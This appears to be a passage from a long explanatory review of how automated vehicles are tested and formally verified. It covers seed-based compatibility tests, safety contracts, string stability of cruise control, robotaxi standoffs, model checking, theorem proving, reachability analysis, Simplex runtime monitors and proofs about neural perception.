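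In this model, a future-proof car must brake no harder than the hardest-braking car in the seed. It must also stop within the distance that the slowest-stopping seed car needs, unless it could safely follow the hardest-braking car that anyone might build. If no car can brake harder than 10 m/s², that exception makes no difference here. The limits are then 6 m/s² for braking and 43.3 metres for stopping distance, so neither new car is future-proof.

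The regulator could add the sharp braker to the seed, which would make more designs future-proof by raising the braking limit to 8 m/s². Or it could add the gentle braker, which would extend the permitted stopping distance to 50 metres. Adding both would make the seed incompatible, so choosing the seed means choosing a convention.

A rule against strong braking seems wrong if a child has just run into the road. The rule follows from the assumption that every car keeps the same gap. On a real road, a car that brakes gently could leave a longer gap, as the RSS formula would require. The case study is better evidence that developers need a shared convention about gaps and braking than that regulators should limit how hard cars brake.

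Developers could check whether a car is future-proof with three experiments: the car behind a copy of itself, behind the seed car, and in front of the seed car. They would have to measure the smallest gap, not just record whether there was a crash. The seed car stops with 1.7 metres to spare behind the sharp braker, but would have had 10 metres to spare behind another seed car. This difference shows that the sharp braker is not future-proof.

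In another of Li and colleagues' case studies, simulated warehouse robots differ only in which of eight nearby squares they give way to, which allows 256 designs. With 38 of these designs, robots reached their goals in reasonable time without colliding when they shared the roads only with copies of themselves. But the largest group of designs that all worked together contained only five. Robots that gave way only to the left inevitably collided with some that gave way only to the right. A company that tests its fleet only against itself could similarly miss collisions with other companies' cars.

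Regulators already use tests of this general kind. UN Regulation 157, for example, specifies cut-in manoeuvres that an automated lane-keeping system must handle. But nobody yet knows how to choose a seed for real traffic, where designs differ in far more than reaction time and braking. Li and colleagues also show that a newly invented design can make existing cars lose their future-proof status, so a certificate might not stay valid.

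### Contracts and circular promises

A regulator can instead specify what each car must guarantee to the others. Engineers call this a contract. It combines an assumption about a system's surroundings with a guarantee about the system, for example "provided the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s², this car will not hit it". Companies that agree on such contracts can keep their software secret. Phan-Minh (2021), in *Contract-based Design*, traces the idea to software. In 1969 Tony Hoare described programs by what must be true before they run and what will then be true afterwards, and in 1981 Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy extended this to networks of programs.

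Contracts can easily become circular. Suppose two cars are merging into one lane, and each guarantees to stay clear provided the other stays clear. If neither stays clear and they collide, both have still kept their contracts, because each car's assumption was false. The two contracts together therefore don't prove that the cars won't collide.

Engineers can break the circle by putting the promises in order of time. Each car guarantees its next move provided that all the cars have behaved properly up to now. Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020), in *Rules of the Road*, build a proof this way for simulated cars that move in steps on a grid. Every car has a backup plan, which is to brake as hard as it can until it stops. No car may make a move that causes a collision or leaves any car, including itself, without a safe backup plan. The proof then runs:

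all backup plans are safe at step t → every car makes a permitted move → all backup plans are safe at step t + 1

If the cars start with safe backup plans, they still have them after the first step, therefore after the second, and so on. Nobody has to assume that the cars will behave correctly in the future, because this follows at each step from the one before.

This can fail if one car breaks its contract, because the other cars' assumptions are then false and their contracts no longer require anything of them. Phan-Minh proposes contracts that also specify what a system must do when an assumption fails. Li and colleagues also object that contracts must be written before the cars go on the road, so they are little help with the vehicles and drivers already there.

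### A small disturbance that grows

A line of cars, which engineers call a platoon, can also fail gradually, without any two neighbours colliding. A platoon is string stable if a disturbance at the front shrinks as it travels to the back, and string unstable if the disturbance grows.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models from 2018. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a set time gap behind the vehicle ahead. They approximated each system with this formula:

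acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − time gap × speed) + k₂ × (speed of car ahead − speed)

The numbers k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds to a wrong gap and to a difference in speed. The formula also includes a delay in measuring the gap and the speed of the car ahead. If the response is weak or late, the gap becomes too short before the car has slowed, and the car then has to drive more slowly than the one ahead to widen it again. The same happens to the next car, but its gap shrinks further and it has to slow down more.

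All seven models were string unstable. In a road test, seven identical cars with cruise control followed a lead car that slowed by 6 miles an hour. The drop in speed grew to 25 miles an hour by the back of the platoon, and the last car's cruise control switched itself off. If the drop had grown by the same factor from each car to the next, that factor would have been about 1.23. The table compares this with an imaginary platoon in which each car passes on only 90% of the drop.

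| Car | Drop in speed, unstable platoon (mph) | Drop in speed, stable platoon (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Follower 1 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Follower 2 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Follower 3 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Follower 4 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Follower 5 | 16.6 | 3.5 |
| Follower 6 | 20.4 | 3.2 |
| Follower 7 | 25.0 | 2.9 |

If the slowdown kept growing from car to car in a platoon travelling at 50 miles an hour, the eleventh follower would have to stop, even though the lead car had slowed only to 44. In a test with two cars, the follower would have slowed by less than 1.5 miles an hour more than the lead car.

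Human drivers may damp changes in speed better than cruise control does. In *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied 25 human drivers following one another at about 39 km/h in Hefei, China. Small changes in speed died out along the line. In a simulated platoon using Gunter and colleagues' cruise-control formula, small changes grew into six waves of slow traffic. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people absorb disturbances because they leave disproportionately large gaps at higher speeds, whereas cruise control keeps a nearly constant time gap.

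This compares real people with a model of older cruise controls, not with robotaxis. Other experiments have shown that human drivers can create traffic jams without an outside cause, for instance when driving in a circle. Gunter and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a single autonomous car smoothed out such traffic waves on a circular track. So automation can amplify or damp disturbances, depending on its design.

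*Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability* (2026) points out that a string-stable platoon can damp small changes in speed and still be unsafe in hard braking. The imaginary stable platoon in the table might handle a drop of 6 miles an hour smoothly but pile up in an emergency stop if the gaps were too short. Engineers have to establish both string stability and safety in hard braking. Cars that receive data from several vehicles ahead can respond sooner, which helps with damping, but this requires cars from different makers to communicate.

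### Standoffs

Cars that never collide can still block each other forever. At an American four-way stop, the first car to arrive goes first, and cars that arrive together give way to the one on their right. If four cars arrive at the same moment, each has another on its right, so all four must wait. Computer scientists call this deadlock, and human drivers usually resolve it with a wave of the hand.

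The step-by-step argument that makes safety contracts work does not work for guarantees that a car will eventually go. If each car guarantees to go eventually only if the others do, they can all wait forever without breaking a contract. A rule must make one of them go first.

Driverless cars have already blocked each other on real streets. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reports that two empty Waymo cars made "minor contact at low speed" on 6 December 2025 while turning round in a dead-end street. They blocked a third Waymo coming the other way, which appeared to have stopped when it sensed them, according to KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). All three cars belonged to one fleet, so running the same software does not prevent a standoff.

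In October 2026 pedestrians filmed a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox blocking one another. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls it the first three-way standoff on film. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), says it happened on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, with parked cars on both sides. In the article, the person filming says that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed and came back. The outlet blames the standoff on different companies' cars having no way to negotiate. About a week later, Alvarez (2026) reported in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that a Waymo had turned into the wrong lane in the city and trapped a Cybercab.

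The videos show that standoffs happen, but not how often or how long they usually last. They attract attention because they are funny, and people rarely film the thousands of narrow streets where two robotaxis pass without trouble.

Cars can cause a similar blockage when they wait for a remote worker. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, which they treat as four-way stops. But some cars asked the company to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo admits in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the requests piled up and the delays added to congestion. It said it was giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

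Cai and colleagues' protocol is meant to guarantee progress as well as safety, whereas RSS does not guarantee progress. Each car counts the steps on which it has failed to move forward and resets the count to zero when it makes progress. When two or more cars want conflicting moves, the one with the highest count goes first, and identity numbers settle ties. Every waiting car therefore eventually gets priority.

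Even this protocol cannot prevent every deadlock. If cars fill all the road around a city block, each may be waiting for the space that the next one occupies. Cai and colleagues therefore guarantee progress only in sparse traffic:

number of cars < spaces in the smallest loop − 1

If the smallest loop has 20 spaces outside its junctions, the proof covers at most 18 cars in the whole network, however large the city is. This limit is very cautious. Simulations of heavier traffic, run 100 times on each of three maps, produced no deadlocks or collisions. But the proof applies only if cars always communicate perfectly, every junction has traffic lights, and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. The protocol shows that safety and progress can be proved together, but it isn't something a city could adopt.

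Real radio links lose messages, and vehicles fail. *Formal verification of decentralized coordination in autonomous multi-agent aerospace systems* (Paul, 2022) gives a computer-checked proof that vehicles using a method with no permanent leader eventually agree on a plan, under stated conditions about failures and communication. The thesis applies this kind of method to air traffic, where regulators can more easily require every participant to follow the same protocol than on roads.

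### When each car has its own goal

A protocol works only if everyone follows it, and companies may prefer rules that get their own passengers home sooner. Game theory offers a way to analyse this. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one. The scores are invented, with car A's first and car B's second:

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| A goes | 2, 1 | −100, −100 |

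If one car goes and the other waits, neither can improve its score by changing its own choice, so this outcome is a Nash equilibrium whichever car goes. A crash or a standoff is not an equilibrium, because either car would do better by waiting in the first case or going in the second.

Ordinary verification checks whether a property holds whatever the other agents do, while rational verification checks whether it holds when they pursue their own goals sensibly. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) describes EVE, a program that takes a model of the agents, a goal for each one and a claim in temporal logic, and checks whether the claim holds in at least one Nash equilibrium or in all of them. At the narrow gap, "the cars do not collide" is true in both equilibria in which each car makes a definite choice, but "Car A goes first" is true in only one of them.

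A developer might want to know whether its car stays safe around any car that acts in its own interest. *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) studies this kind of question, in which one agent commits to a strategy and the others respond rationally. The answer can be more useful than a worst-case analysis, which would have to include drivers who crash on purpose.

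But a property that holds in every equilibrium can still fail on the road, because each car may choose sensibly for a different equilibrium. If A expects B to wait and B expects A to wait, both go and crash. If each expects the other to go, neither moves. This is the problem of conventions again, and the cars need a shared rule to solve it.

To use rational verification, a developer would also have to know the other cars' goals, which are as confidential as the rest of their software. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (2022) shows that one version of the problem, in which agents try to maximise their long-run average score, is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists generally expect the time required in the worst case to grow extremely fast as the problem gets larger. Relying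 on everyone else to behave rationally is also risky when lives are at stake. Rational verification seems better suited to checking whether a set of traffic rules encourages selfish driving than to proving that a car will not kill anyone.

### Drivers who have signed nothing

Human drivers have not agreed to a contract, and no company can update them as it can a car's software, but a developer still has to assume something about how they will behave. Without any assumptions, a car would have to be ready for everything physically possible. It could not use an ordinary two-way road, because an oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line at any moment.

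Assuming that people obey the rules is no better, since most of the vehicles in Maierhofer and colleagues' motorway recordings broke at least one. In 2009 one of Google's early driverless cars got stuck at a four-way stop because, as The Week recounts, it kept waiting for the other drivers to stop completely while they kept inching forward. That mistake only delayed the car, but wrongly assuming that a driver will stop at a red light can kill someone, so that assumption needs much stronger evidence.

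Developers also can't rely on averages, because drivers often don't keep the average following distance. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 11 drivers made 109 runs under the same conditions to show how much these distances vary. Even an assumption that held for 95% of drivers would fail 50,000 times a day in a fleet that met a million drivers a day. Developers therefore have to consider both common and rare behavior, and assume less where a wrong assumption would do more harm.

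Human drivers also make assumptions about driverless cars. Fortune (2015) reported that human drivers had rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, possibly because the cars were too cautious. At the time, Google was making the cars drive more like people, for example by creeping forward at stop signs. Sixteen accidents are too few to show that caution was the cause, and the figures don't include a comparison with human-driven cars.

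Li and colleagues suggest that a seed could include the agents already on the road. Human drivers are hard to include because a seed has to be compatible, and people crash into one another every day. The theory allows a regulator to ignore outcomes below a certain probability. The regulator could instead use simulated careful drivers as the seed, but then the test would not measure how the car copes with a drunk driver.

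A car can also keep checking whether its assumption about a particular driver still holds. Imagine that a driverless car has a green light while a driver approaches from the side at 15 metres a second (54 km/h). The braking needed to stop at the red light is:

required braking = speed² ÷ (2 × distance to the line)

At 60 metres from the line, the driver needs to brake at about 1.9 m/s² to stop, which is easy, and most people would expect the driver to do so. At 28 metres, the driver needs to brake at 4 m/s². If the driver still hasn't slowed, the driverless car could stop relying on the red light and assume the other car will enter the junction. The driver will reach the line in about 1.9 seconds, so the driverless car can defensibly trust the driver up to this point only if it can still stop or get clear in that time.

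## Proving that vehicles keep to the rules

A formal proof covers every situation that a mathematical model of the car allows, including those nobody would think to test, while a road test shows what the car did in one situation. For example, if a lorry must never pull into a gap before the vehicle behind has made room, a proof can show that no sequence of messages, delays and speeds in the model leads the lorry to break that rule.

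The proof is only about the model. It applies to a real lorry if the lorry brakes, steers and receives messages as the model describes, and it helps people only if the rule is the right one. Engineers also have to trust the software that checks the proof.

Engineers mainly use four methods to check that vehicles keep to the rules. Model checking searches everything a program can do, theorem proving derives a result from equations, reachability analysis calculates where each vehicle could be, and runtime monitoring checks a vehicle while it drives. Of the 181 papers on autonomous robots that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed, 130 used model checking, 24 used runtime monitoring and 18 used theorem proving.

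### Model checking

A model checker takes a rule, usually written in temporal logic, and a model that lists a system's possible states and the moves between them. It follows every move from the starting state and checks the rule as it goes. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led there so engineers can replay them. If it runs out of new states without finding a violation, the rule holds everywhere in the model.

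*Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) studies platoons in which a professional driver leads and the other vehicles follow automatically. To join in the middle, a vehicle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen position to drop back, and agrees to the request once there is room. A person then steers the joining vehicle into the lane. Automatic speed control comes on first, and automatic steering comes on only when the vehicle has moved up close behind the one ahead.

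A program in each vehicle decides when to take these steps. It keeps a record of facts, such as "the leader has agreed", and chooses its next action from them. Kamali and colleagues verified a range of rules, including these:

- A vehicle never starts changing lane to join unless it has recorded the leader's agreement.
- It never switches to automatic steering unless it has recorded that it is close enough to the vehicle ahead.
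- If it asks to join and receives agreement, it eventually starts to change lane.
- Whenever a vehicle has received agreement, the vehicle behind its place has already made room.
- Joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds, and leaving takes between 30 and 50.

The first three rules concern the decisions of one program, while the others concern cooperation and timing across the platoon. Kamali and colleagues needed a different model checker for each group. AJPF could analyse the actual code that controlled the vehicles, but it could not handle time, and it took 12 hours to check some properties of a single vehicle's program. Uppaal could handle time and checked a leader and three followers in under three seconds, but only in a simplified model.

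To check the program with AJPF, the researchers removed all time limits from their model of the vehicle and its radio. A lane change could then take any length of time, so the looser model allowed everything the timed one did. If the program never breaks a rule in the looser model, it never breaks that rule in the timed one. For Uppaal, they kept the clocks and replaced each program with a small diagram of its incoming and outgoing messages. They could combine the two results because no rule mixed timing with the program's internal reasoning, and they assumed that the program computed fast enough to add no delay.

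The number of states explains why AJPF could not check the whole platoon. Suppose each vehicle is either cruising, braking or stopped:

| Vehicles | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 |
| 10 | 59,049 |
| 20 | About 3.5 billion |

Each extra vehicle multiplies the total by three, and computer scientists call this growth state explosion. Real programs have far more than three states. Kamali and colleagues' program had 1,396, so three followers could be in up to 2.7 billion combinations. The researchers merged states that looked the same from outside, which reduced the program to 34 states, and then built a timed model with 29 states from the result. Three copies of that model have about 24,000 combinations, not counting the clocks.

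A model checker can also miss a fault because of a mistake in the model. In Kamali and colleagues' first version of the model, every lane change that the program ordered succeeded, so AJPF could not detect that the program had no plan for a failed one. The researchers discovered the problem when they ran the program in a driving simulator, and they corrected both the model and the program. They still assumed that radio messages always arrive, so their result does not cover a platoon that loses communication.

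### Theorem proving

Kamali and colleagues would have to run Uppaal again if they added a fourth follower. A theorem prover can cover platoons of every length at once, because it works with formulas instead of listing states. It needs equations for how the cars move, a description of what each car may do, and the property to prove. A person usually supplies the main idea, often an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. The prover checks the reasoning line by line. The proof then holds for every speed, distance and braking rate that meets the stated conditions.

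Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), proved that cars on a motorway never collide if they all follow a certain rule, however many cars and lanes there are. Their invariant compares the places where two cars would come to rest:

latest stopping point of the rear car = position + speed² ÷ (2 × b)

earliest stopping point of the front car = position + speed² ÷ (2 × B)

Here b is the weakest emergency braking of any car and B is the strongest. A pair of cars is safe if the rear car, braking at b, would stop before reaching the point where the front car would stop if it braked at B.

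A car may brake at any time and, if it has stopped, stay stopped. It may do anything else only if the gap ahead is larger than a minimum. Mobileye's RSS, published six years later, uses the same formula for this minimum. In the RSS example with a half-second response time, the minimum is 40.4 metres.

Suppose the gap in that example is only 30 metres. The rear car's latest stopping point is 50 metres ahead of its current position, and the front car's earliest stopping point is 55 metres ahead of that same position, so the cars are safe for now. But if the rear car accelerated for half a second, its latest stopping point would move to 65.4 metres, so it has to brake.

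Three cars in a row form two neighbouring pairs. If both pairs are safe, then:

rear car's latest stopping point < middle car's earliest ≤ middle car's latest < front car's earliest

The rear car is therefore also safe behind the front car, although it measures only the distance to the middle one. The same argument works for any number of cars, so each car needs to monitor only the one directly ahead. Reaction delays cannot add up to a crash further back, because every car already has room to stop.

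Lane changes are harder because two cars may merge at once, one ahead of a third car and one behind it. If each merging car asks the car ahead of its gap to speed up and the car behind to slow down, the third car receives both requests. Loos and colleagues avoid this by modelling a lane change as a car that appears in one lane and later disappears from the other, so that it exists in both while it crosses the line. It may appear in a lane only if it forms a safe pair with the car ahead and another with the car behind. Every neighbouring pair is then safe, so the earlier proof still applies. If engineers change the cruise control, they have to redo only the part of the proof about two cars.

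The theorem assumes straight lanes, accurate sensors, updates that always arrive on time, and cars that all obey the rule. If a human driver cuts in too closely, the new pair is not safe and the proof no longer applies. The theorem covers safety but not liveness. Loos and colleagues left curved lanes and inaccurate sensors for future work.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts with a range of possible positions and speeds for each vehicle and calculates every position it could reach a moment later. Suppose a car's front bumper is between 0 and 1 metre along a road, its speed is between 19 and 21 metres a second, and it may do anything from braking at 8 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s². After one second:

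nearest position = 0 + 19 × 1 − ½ × 8 × 1² = 15 m

furthest position = 1 + 21 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 23 m

A van ahead has its rear bumper 30 metres along the road and is travelling at 10 metres a second. With the same limits on braking and acceleration, the bumper will be between 36 and 41 metres along after one second. This range is 13 metres from the car's, and the two do not overlap at any time during that second, so no combination of choices can cause a crash in that time. After two seconds, however, the car could be up to 47 metres along and the van might have stopped at about 36, so the analysis can no longer rule out a crash.

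Software repeats this calculation in small steps and follows each change in what a vehicle is doing, such as the start of a lane change. Any approximation must make the ranges too large rather than too small. If the ranges never overlap, the vehicles are safe in the model. If they do overlap, either a crash is possible or the approximation was too rough.

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for several vehicles at once. Engineers write each vehicle's decision rules in Python and add a map and a model of the sensors. On a laptop, the tool took 90 seconds to verify a scenario with seven cars in five parallel lanes, which involved 37 combinations of driving modes. In another scenario, it showed that three cars would keep at least a metre apart on straight lanes, but it found a possible violation when the researchers switched to a map with curved lanes.

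Verse saves time by examining only the combinations of modes that the vehicles can reach. Li, Braught and colleagues compared it with an existing tool, JuliaReach, on a platoon in which each vehicle brakes when one ahead comes within 18 metres. The vehicles had to stay at least 1 metre apart, and the true smallest gap was between 11.5 and 12.9 metres.

| Vehicles | Combinations examined by Verse | Verse: time | JuliaReach: time | Verse: gap proved | JuliaReach: gap proved |
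|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 9 | 1.8 s | 77.5 s | 11.13 m | 11.88 m |
| 3 | 7 of 27 | 6.2 s | 242.6 s | 7.70 m | 11.90 m |
| 4 | 11 of 81 | 21.5 s | 446.8 s | 4.26 m | 11.97 m |

Verse was 21 to 42 times as fast on the platoon, but the gap it could prove shrank by about 3.4 metres with each extra vehicle. If that continued, it would prove a gap of only about 0.8 metres for five vehicles, which is too small to show that the platoon was safe. The real gap would be more than ten times as large.

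Verse loses precision because it stores the range of positions and the range of speeds separately. In the first example, the car can be 23 metres along the road after a second only if it has been accelerating, in which case its speed is also 23 metres a second. Verse also allows for a car that is 23 metres along and travelling at only 11 metres a second, which is impossible. Such errors add up each time a vehicle switches modes. In the platoon, uncertainty about when one vehicle brakes also carries over to the vehicle behind.

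Verse also cannot represent a cruise control that continuously adjusts its acceleration to the position of the car ahead, so it could not analyse the string-unstable platoons that Gunter and colleagues tested. It usually predicts motion from simulated runs, and Hsieh (2023), in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, describes the guarantees from such methods as statistical. A result from Verse is therefore weaker in this respect than Loos and colleagues' theorem, though it covers more complicated driving.

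### Runtime monitoring

Engineers can also leave the complicated software unproved and check its decisions while the car drives. The best-known design for this is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety, which keeps it simple enough to verify.

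The monitor checks the latest measurements and the planned action against a proven condition, then either allows the action or hands control to the safe controller. It has to intervene while the safe controller can still prevent a crash. For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres a second towards a stationary lorry, with a safe controller that brakes at 4 m/s². If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the car could accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks, the monitor has to intervene when the lorry is at least 53 metres away. If it waits until 45 metres, the car will hit the lorry even if the safe controller has been perfectly verified.

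A monitor can also check whether a real program stays within the conditions of a proof. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) does this for Autoware, an open-source driving system that researchers and companies use on real vehicles. Ishii studied the component that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. The path is a series of target points, each with a position and a speed.

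The component's code was too complicated to verify directly, so Ishii used a simpler model that allows any steering and acceleration that meet certain conditions. Ishii proved with a theorem prover that a car in this model stays close to the arc leading to its target, and that some series of commands will bring it there at the right speed. The monitor then checked whether Autoware met the model's conditions in recordings of simulated drives around Shinjuku in Tokyo.

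Ishii attempted 163 driving tasks in each of two simulators and divided the recordings into thousands of short stretches. The table shows the results when the car had to pass within 0.2 metres of the target, at a speed within 0.8 metres a second of the planned one:

| Result | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Met all conditions and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met all conditions but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
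| Broke a condition but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a condition and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| Did not meet the starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The car never missed a target while it met all the conditions. This is useful evidence because the proof shows only that suitable commands exist, not that Autoware will choose them. The figures exclude 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one that failed without producing a recording.

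Ishii ran the monitor only on recordings, so it never overrode Autoware. The monitor would be fast enough to use during a drive, but Ishii left that for future work. If it had been in control, it would have intervened needlessly in about 1% of the stretches, where the car broke a condition but still reached its target. The study also did not deal with collisions. Autoware could stay within 20 centimetres of its path and still hit a pedestrian standing on it.

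### When the car has to recognise a pedestrian

A proof about a planner depends on an accurate list of the objects around the car, as do the RSS formulas. In a modern driverless car, neural networks produce that list from camera images and other sensor data, so the proof does not guarantee the safety of a pedestrian the networks miss. Some newer systems use a single network to turn sensor data into a planned path, so they have no separate planner to verify.

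*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes two ways to prove some properties of a neural network. One is to translate the network and the property into a large logical formula or optimisation problem, which a solver then tries to solve. The other is to check a grid of inputs and use a limit on how fast the network's output can change to cover the points in between. But Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) that such methods remain too slow for the large networks in modern driving systems.

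The number of possible images is one obstacle. Hsieh considers a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 possible levels for each value:

possible images = 256^(224 × 224 × 3) ≈ 10^362,500

There is also no exact definition of which of these images show a pedestrian, so a theorem prover has no precise property to check. A pedestrian may be half hidden, carrying an umbrella or lit from behind, and even people sometimes disagree about what a blurred picture shows.

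### Bounding the error

Hsieh solves this by treating the camera and the network as one component. The network's estimate of a lane's position can be compared with the true position, even though nobody can say exactly what every image of a lane should look like. The engineer first works out how large an error the rest of the car can tolerate, then proves that the car stays safe as long as the error is smaller, and finally tests the camera and network together to estimate how often they stay within that limit.

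Suppose an engineer proves that a car will stay in its lane if every estimate of its sideways position is accurate to within 30 centimetres. If tests show that the network making these estimates is off by more than that in one image in 10,000, and the camera takes ten images a second, this will happen about every 17 minutes. A single bad estimate may do no harm, because the car barely moves sideways in a tenth of a second. A low sun that causes bad estimates for three seconds is much more dangerous, even if the average error rate is the same.

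Hsieh applied this method to a lane-keeping vehicle, a farm robot that follows rows of maize and a group of drones, and tested it in detailed simulations. The final guarantee is probabilistic and depends on whether the test images resemble what the car will encounter. The method works better for lanes than for pedestrians, because an engineer can limit the distance between a lane's estimated and true positions, but a pedestrian whom the network misses entirely has no estimated position to compare with the true one.

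### A simpler detector as a backup

Another group of researchers avoids proving anything about the neural network and adds a simpler detector whose limits they can prove. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, analysed an older, non-learned program that finds obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. They showed that it always detects an obstacle if:

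height of the obstacle ≥ k × distance + c

The values of k and c depend on the sensor and the program's settings. In this invented example, k is 0.01 and c is 0.2 metres. The car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s².

| Obstacle | Height | Certain detection up to | Highest speed at which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing child | 1.1 m | 90 m | 90 km/h |
| Large box | 0.5 m | 30 m | 49 km/h |
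| Person lying in the road | 0.3 m | 10 m | 26 km/h |

The developer therefore has to decide how small an obstacle the guarantee should cover, and covering smaller obstacles requires a slower car or a better sensor.

The detector is part of a Simplex design called *Perception Simplex* (2022). If the neural network misses an obstacle that the simple detector has found, the safety system takes over and stops the car. The simple detector does not classify obstacles, so it would not have needed to identify Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. But it cannot determine whether an obstacle is in the car's lane, so the car may stop for something beside the road.

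In 2026 Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tried to reduce this unnecessary braking by letting the safety system use the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally forbid a safety system to rely on such unverified information. The researchers argue that a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway, and they prove that the original guarantee still holds if obstacle detection is the only thing that fails. But if the network misses an obstacle and also misplaces the lane, the new design is riskier than the old one, because the safety system may place the obstacle in another lane.

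The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary. It also covers vehicles that are moving away, which makes it useful on motorways. It does not cover people or vehicles that cross the car's path, as Herzberg was doing when she walked across the road. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tested their lane-based design in a simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic.

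### Proofs from data

A car's motion is hard to model exactly because it depends on tyres, load, slope and weather. Researchers are therefore developing proofs that start from recorded data. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) reviews several hundred papers on this subject.

Many of these proofs use a barrier certificate, a formula that gives every state of the system a number, with low numbers for the starting states and high numbers for the unsafe ones. If the number never rises as the system moves, the system cannot get from a starting state to an unsafe one. For a car braking towards a parked lorry, the formula could be the car's stopping point, which starts short of the lorry and does not move forward as long as the car brakes hard enough. If researchers fail to find a barrier certificate, they still don't know whether the car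 is safe, since it may be safe for a reason that their formulas cannot express.

To build a certificate from data, researchers have to draw conclusions about states they have not recorded. Samari and colleagues describe three ways to justify this:

- **Statistics.** If the recordings are a random sample of future driving, the certificate holds with a stated probability.
- **Limits on change.** Suppose a car stops in 50 metres from 20 metres a second, and an extra metre a second never adds more than 6 metres. Then it stops within 53 metres from any speed up to 20.5 metres a second, even if nobody tested those speeds.
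- **Known structure.** If engineers know that a heavier load always lengthens the braking distance, a test with the heaviest load also covers all the lighter ones.

Each method needs an assumption that the data alone cannot prove. An engineer has to know that the sample is representative, that 6 metres is the limit, or that load has the same effect on ice. Covering a range with closely spaced tests also becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Testing every combination of ten values per factor takes a million tests for six factors and a trillion for twelve.

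### Use in commercial cars

Published proofs cover only small parts of commercial driving software. Ishii cites a study by König and colleagues, who found failures in an industrial planner by model checking and then reproduced them in simulation. Nenchev and colleagues verified safety properties of the code for an adaptive cruise control. But Ishii concludes from earlier surveys that few studies have applied formal verification to the controller code of a practical driving system.

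Work on learned components is even rarer. Only 31 of the 181 papers that Azaiez and colleagues reviewed dealt with them, and no more than six of those appeared in any one year. The studies of lane-keeping, backup detectors and Autoware relied on simulators or recorded sensor data, while Kamali and colleagues also ran their program on small outdoor rovers. None of these studies verified a complete robotaxi. Companies may have proved more about their own cars than they have published, but outsiders cannot check those proofs without seeing the assumptions behind them.

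## What miles on the road can and cannot show

Driving on the road tests the whole car, from the neural networks to the tyres, among real drivers, whereas a proof covers a model of one part of the car. But serious crashes are rare, so a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record can show whether its cars are safe or have just been lucky.

### How far is far enough

Nidhi Kalra, who later co-wrote the RAND argument for releasing slightly safer cars early, had worked out the distance in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, start from the American death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet kills people at exactly that rate. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is:

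chance of no death = (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ

This chance shrinks as the fleet drives further. Once it falls to 5%, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck for a fleet as dangerous as human drivers. Statisticians then say with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than theirs. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

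Even a good fleet can easily fail this test of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance of passing is 5% for a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers, 22% for one with half the human death rate, and 74% for one with a tenth of it.

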